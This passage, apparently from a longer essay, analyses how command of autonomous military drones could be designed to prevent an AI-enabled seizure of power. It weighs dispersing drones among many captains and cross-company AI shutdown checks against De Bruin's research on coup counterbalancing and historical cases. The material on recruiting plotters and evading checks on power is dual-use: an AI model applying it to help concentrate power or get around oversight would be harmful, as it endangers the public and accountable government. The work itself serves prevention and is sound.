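The party's own rules might be more useful to a designer than the constitution, because some of them are procedural. If guards had followed the rule that only the Central Committee could remove its members, they would have refused to help arrest the Gang of Four in 1976, but also Beria in 1953, whose ministry his colleagues had good reason to fear. Such a design protects whoever already holds a seat, and it gives anyone seeking power a reason to try to control the Central Committee's vote. In practice, it binds the guards to the ruling body as a group for a short list of acts.

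Davidson told Filan that preventing an AI-enabled seizure of power "sometimes feels a bit hopeless" in countries whose ruler starts from a strong position. The best he could suggest was that others who still had some power should see the danger early and outmanoeuvre the ruler.

### Many commanders instead of one

As a second proposal, Davidson and colleagues suggest that armies could keep their existing chain of command and give each lower-ranking officer a small group of autonomous weapons. A general could then use a large force only through those officers, and this check wouldn't depend on a machine's judgement. In the compound, each drone would accept orders from one captain, and neither the chairman nor the committee of seven would have a key that worked on it.

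Dividing command among many captains restores much of the bargaining that a leader faces with a human army. He must persuade, reward or frighten the captains, and each of them will try to guess what the others will do. Suppose twenty captains each control fifty drones, and a plotter needs to recruit eight captains. If each one he approaches has a one-in-five chance of betraying him, as in the committee example, he stays undetected only 17 per cent of the time. When the leader dies, the drones keep working and no single person inherits them, so contenders for the succession have to court the captains.

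Dividing the drones among many captains restores less of a check than it seems to, because only the captains can refuse. In 1953 the marshal who refused to help arrest Beria was one of many people who might have done so, down to the men who relieved the Kremlin guards. A captain with fifty drones has no soldiers to persuade. He is also easy to replace. Yang Shangkun found a new commander for Xu's army within days, and an official could reassign a captain's drones in a minute.

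Dispersal also creates more people who could start a plot. If each captain had a 1 per cent chance per year of using his drones in a plot of his own, the chance that at least one of twenty would do so would be about 18 per cent a year, and with a hundred captains it would be about 63 per cent. Each would have a smaller force, but a small force in the right place can be enough for a plot to succeed.

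### What happens when rulers set forces against each other

Rulers have often gone further than dividing command and built rival forces outside the army's control, such as presidential guards and armed police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) tests it with sixteen case studies and new data on state security forces in many countries over time. De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), draws on data from 110 countries over fifty years.

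| Outcome | What De Bruin found |
|---|---|
| Coup attempts | No fewer; a new rival force can provoke them |
| Success of an attempt | Less likely |
| Escalation to civil war | More likely |

Why coup attempts fail matters for the design of automated forces. De Bruin compared two ways that rival forces might stop a coup, by making it harder for plotters to coordinate or by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. She found that the second was the main reason. A presidential guard fights partly because its members expect to lose their positions if the ruler falls.

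Her finding weakens the case for splitting drones among captains in one army, since the split mainly makes coordination harder. Captains who would keep their jobs under any winner have no strong reason to resist a coup. A separate automated guard whose officers depend on the ruler would be closer to the forces she studied, but it would bring back the loyalty to one man that the proposal was supposed to prevent.

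Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état* reports that counterbalancing was not associated with fewer coup attempts. De Bruin explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that the strategy can even provoke them by causing resentment in the army. In Ghana, one of the countries in her book, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment with better equipment than the army's, and army officers complained bitterly. They overthrew him in February 1966 while he was travelling in Asia. The guard, which had reason to resist, fought for hours at his residence before surrendering.

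Counterbalancing also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, according to the summary of the book in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). Fighting can continue when soldiers resist instead of joining the apparent winner. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes, however, that coup attempts in general are not especially likely to lead to civil war.

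These results have limits. Rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to build a rival force, which could make counterbalancing look worse at deterring attempts than it is. A reviewer in the journal of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wanted to see how the results changed with different measures of counterbalancing. The reviewer's own research had also found counterbalancing unimpressive at preventing coups. All the forces in the data consisted of people, not automated systems.

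Automation could push the effects either way. An automated guard has fewer members for the army to envy, but it would take money from the human army, whose officers might resent losing their regiments more than Ghana's officers resented a well-equipped guard. The guard would probably resist coups more stubbornly, because its commander would be losing drones instead of men, so coups might fail more often and fights might last longer.

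Supporters of dispersed command can answer that a long fight between factions may still be better than one man's quiet and permanent victory. In his reply to Filan, Davidson said he wants broad agreement, before the machines arrive, that military systems should report to many different people, so that a head of state would find it hard to take control of them all. He also suggested a check inside each machine, with one company's AI controlling a robot and another company's AI able to shut the robot down.

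In China, the first obstacle to dispersed command would be the chairman of the Central Military Commission. The People's Armed Police, which handles internal security, used to answer to both the government and the military. Since January 2018 it has answered only to the Commission, so the chairman now commands both the army and the force best placed to check it. Under dispersed command, he would have to accept hundreds of captains whose drones he could not order directly. He might agree if he feared his generals more than his captains, but he would want to keep the power to move drones from one captain to another, and he could use that power to put them all under one man.
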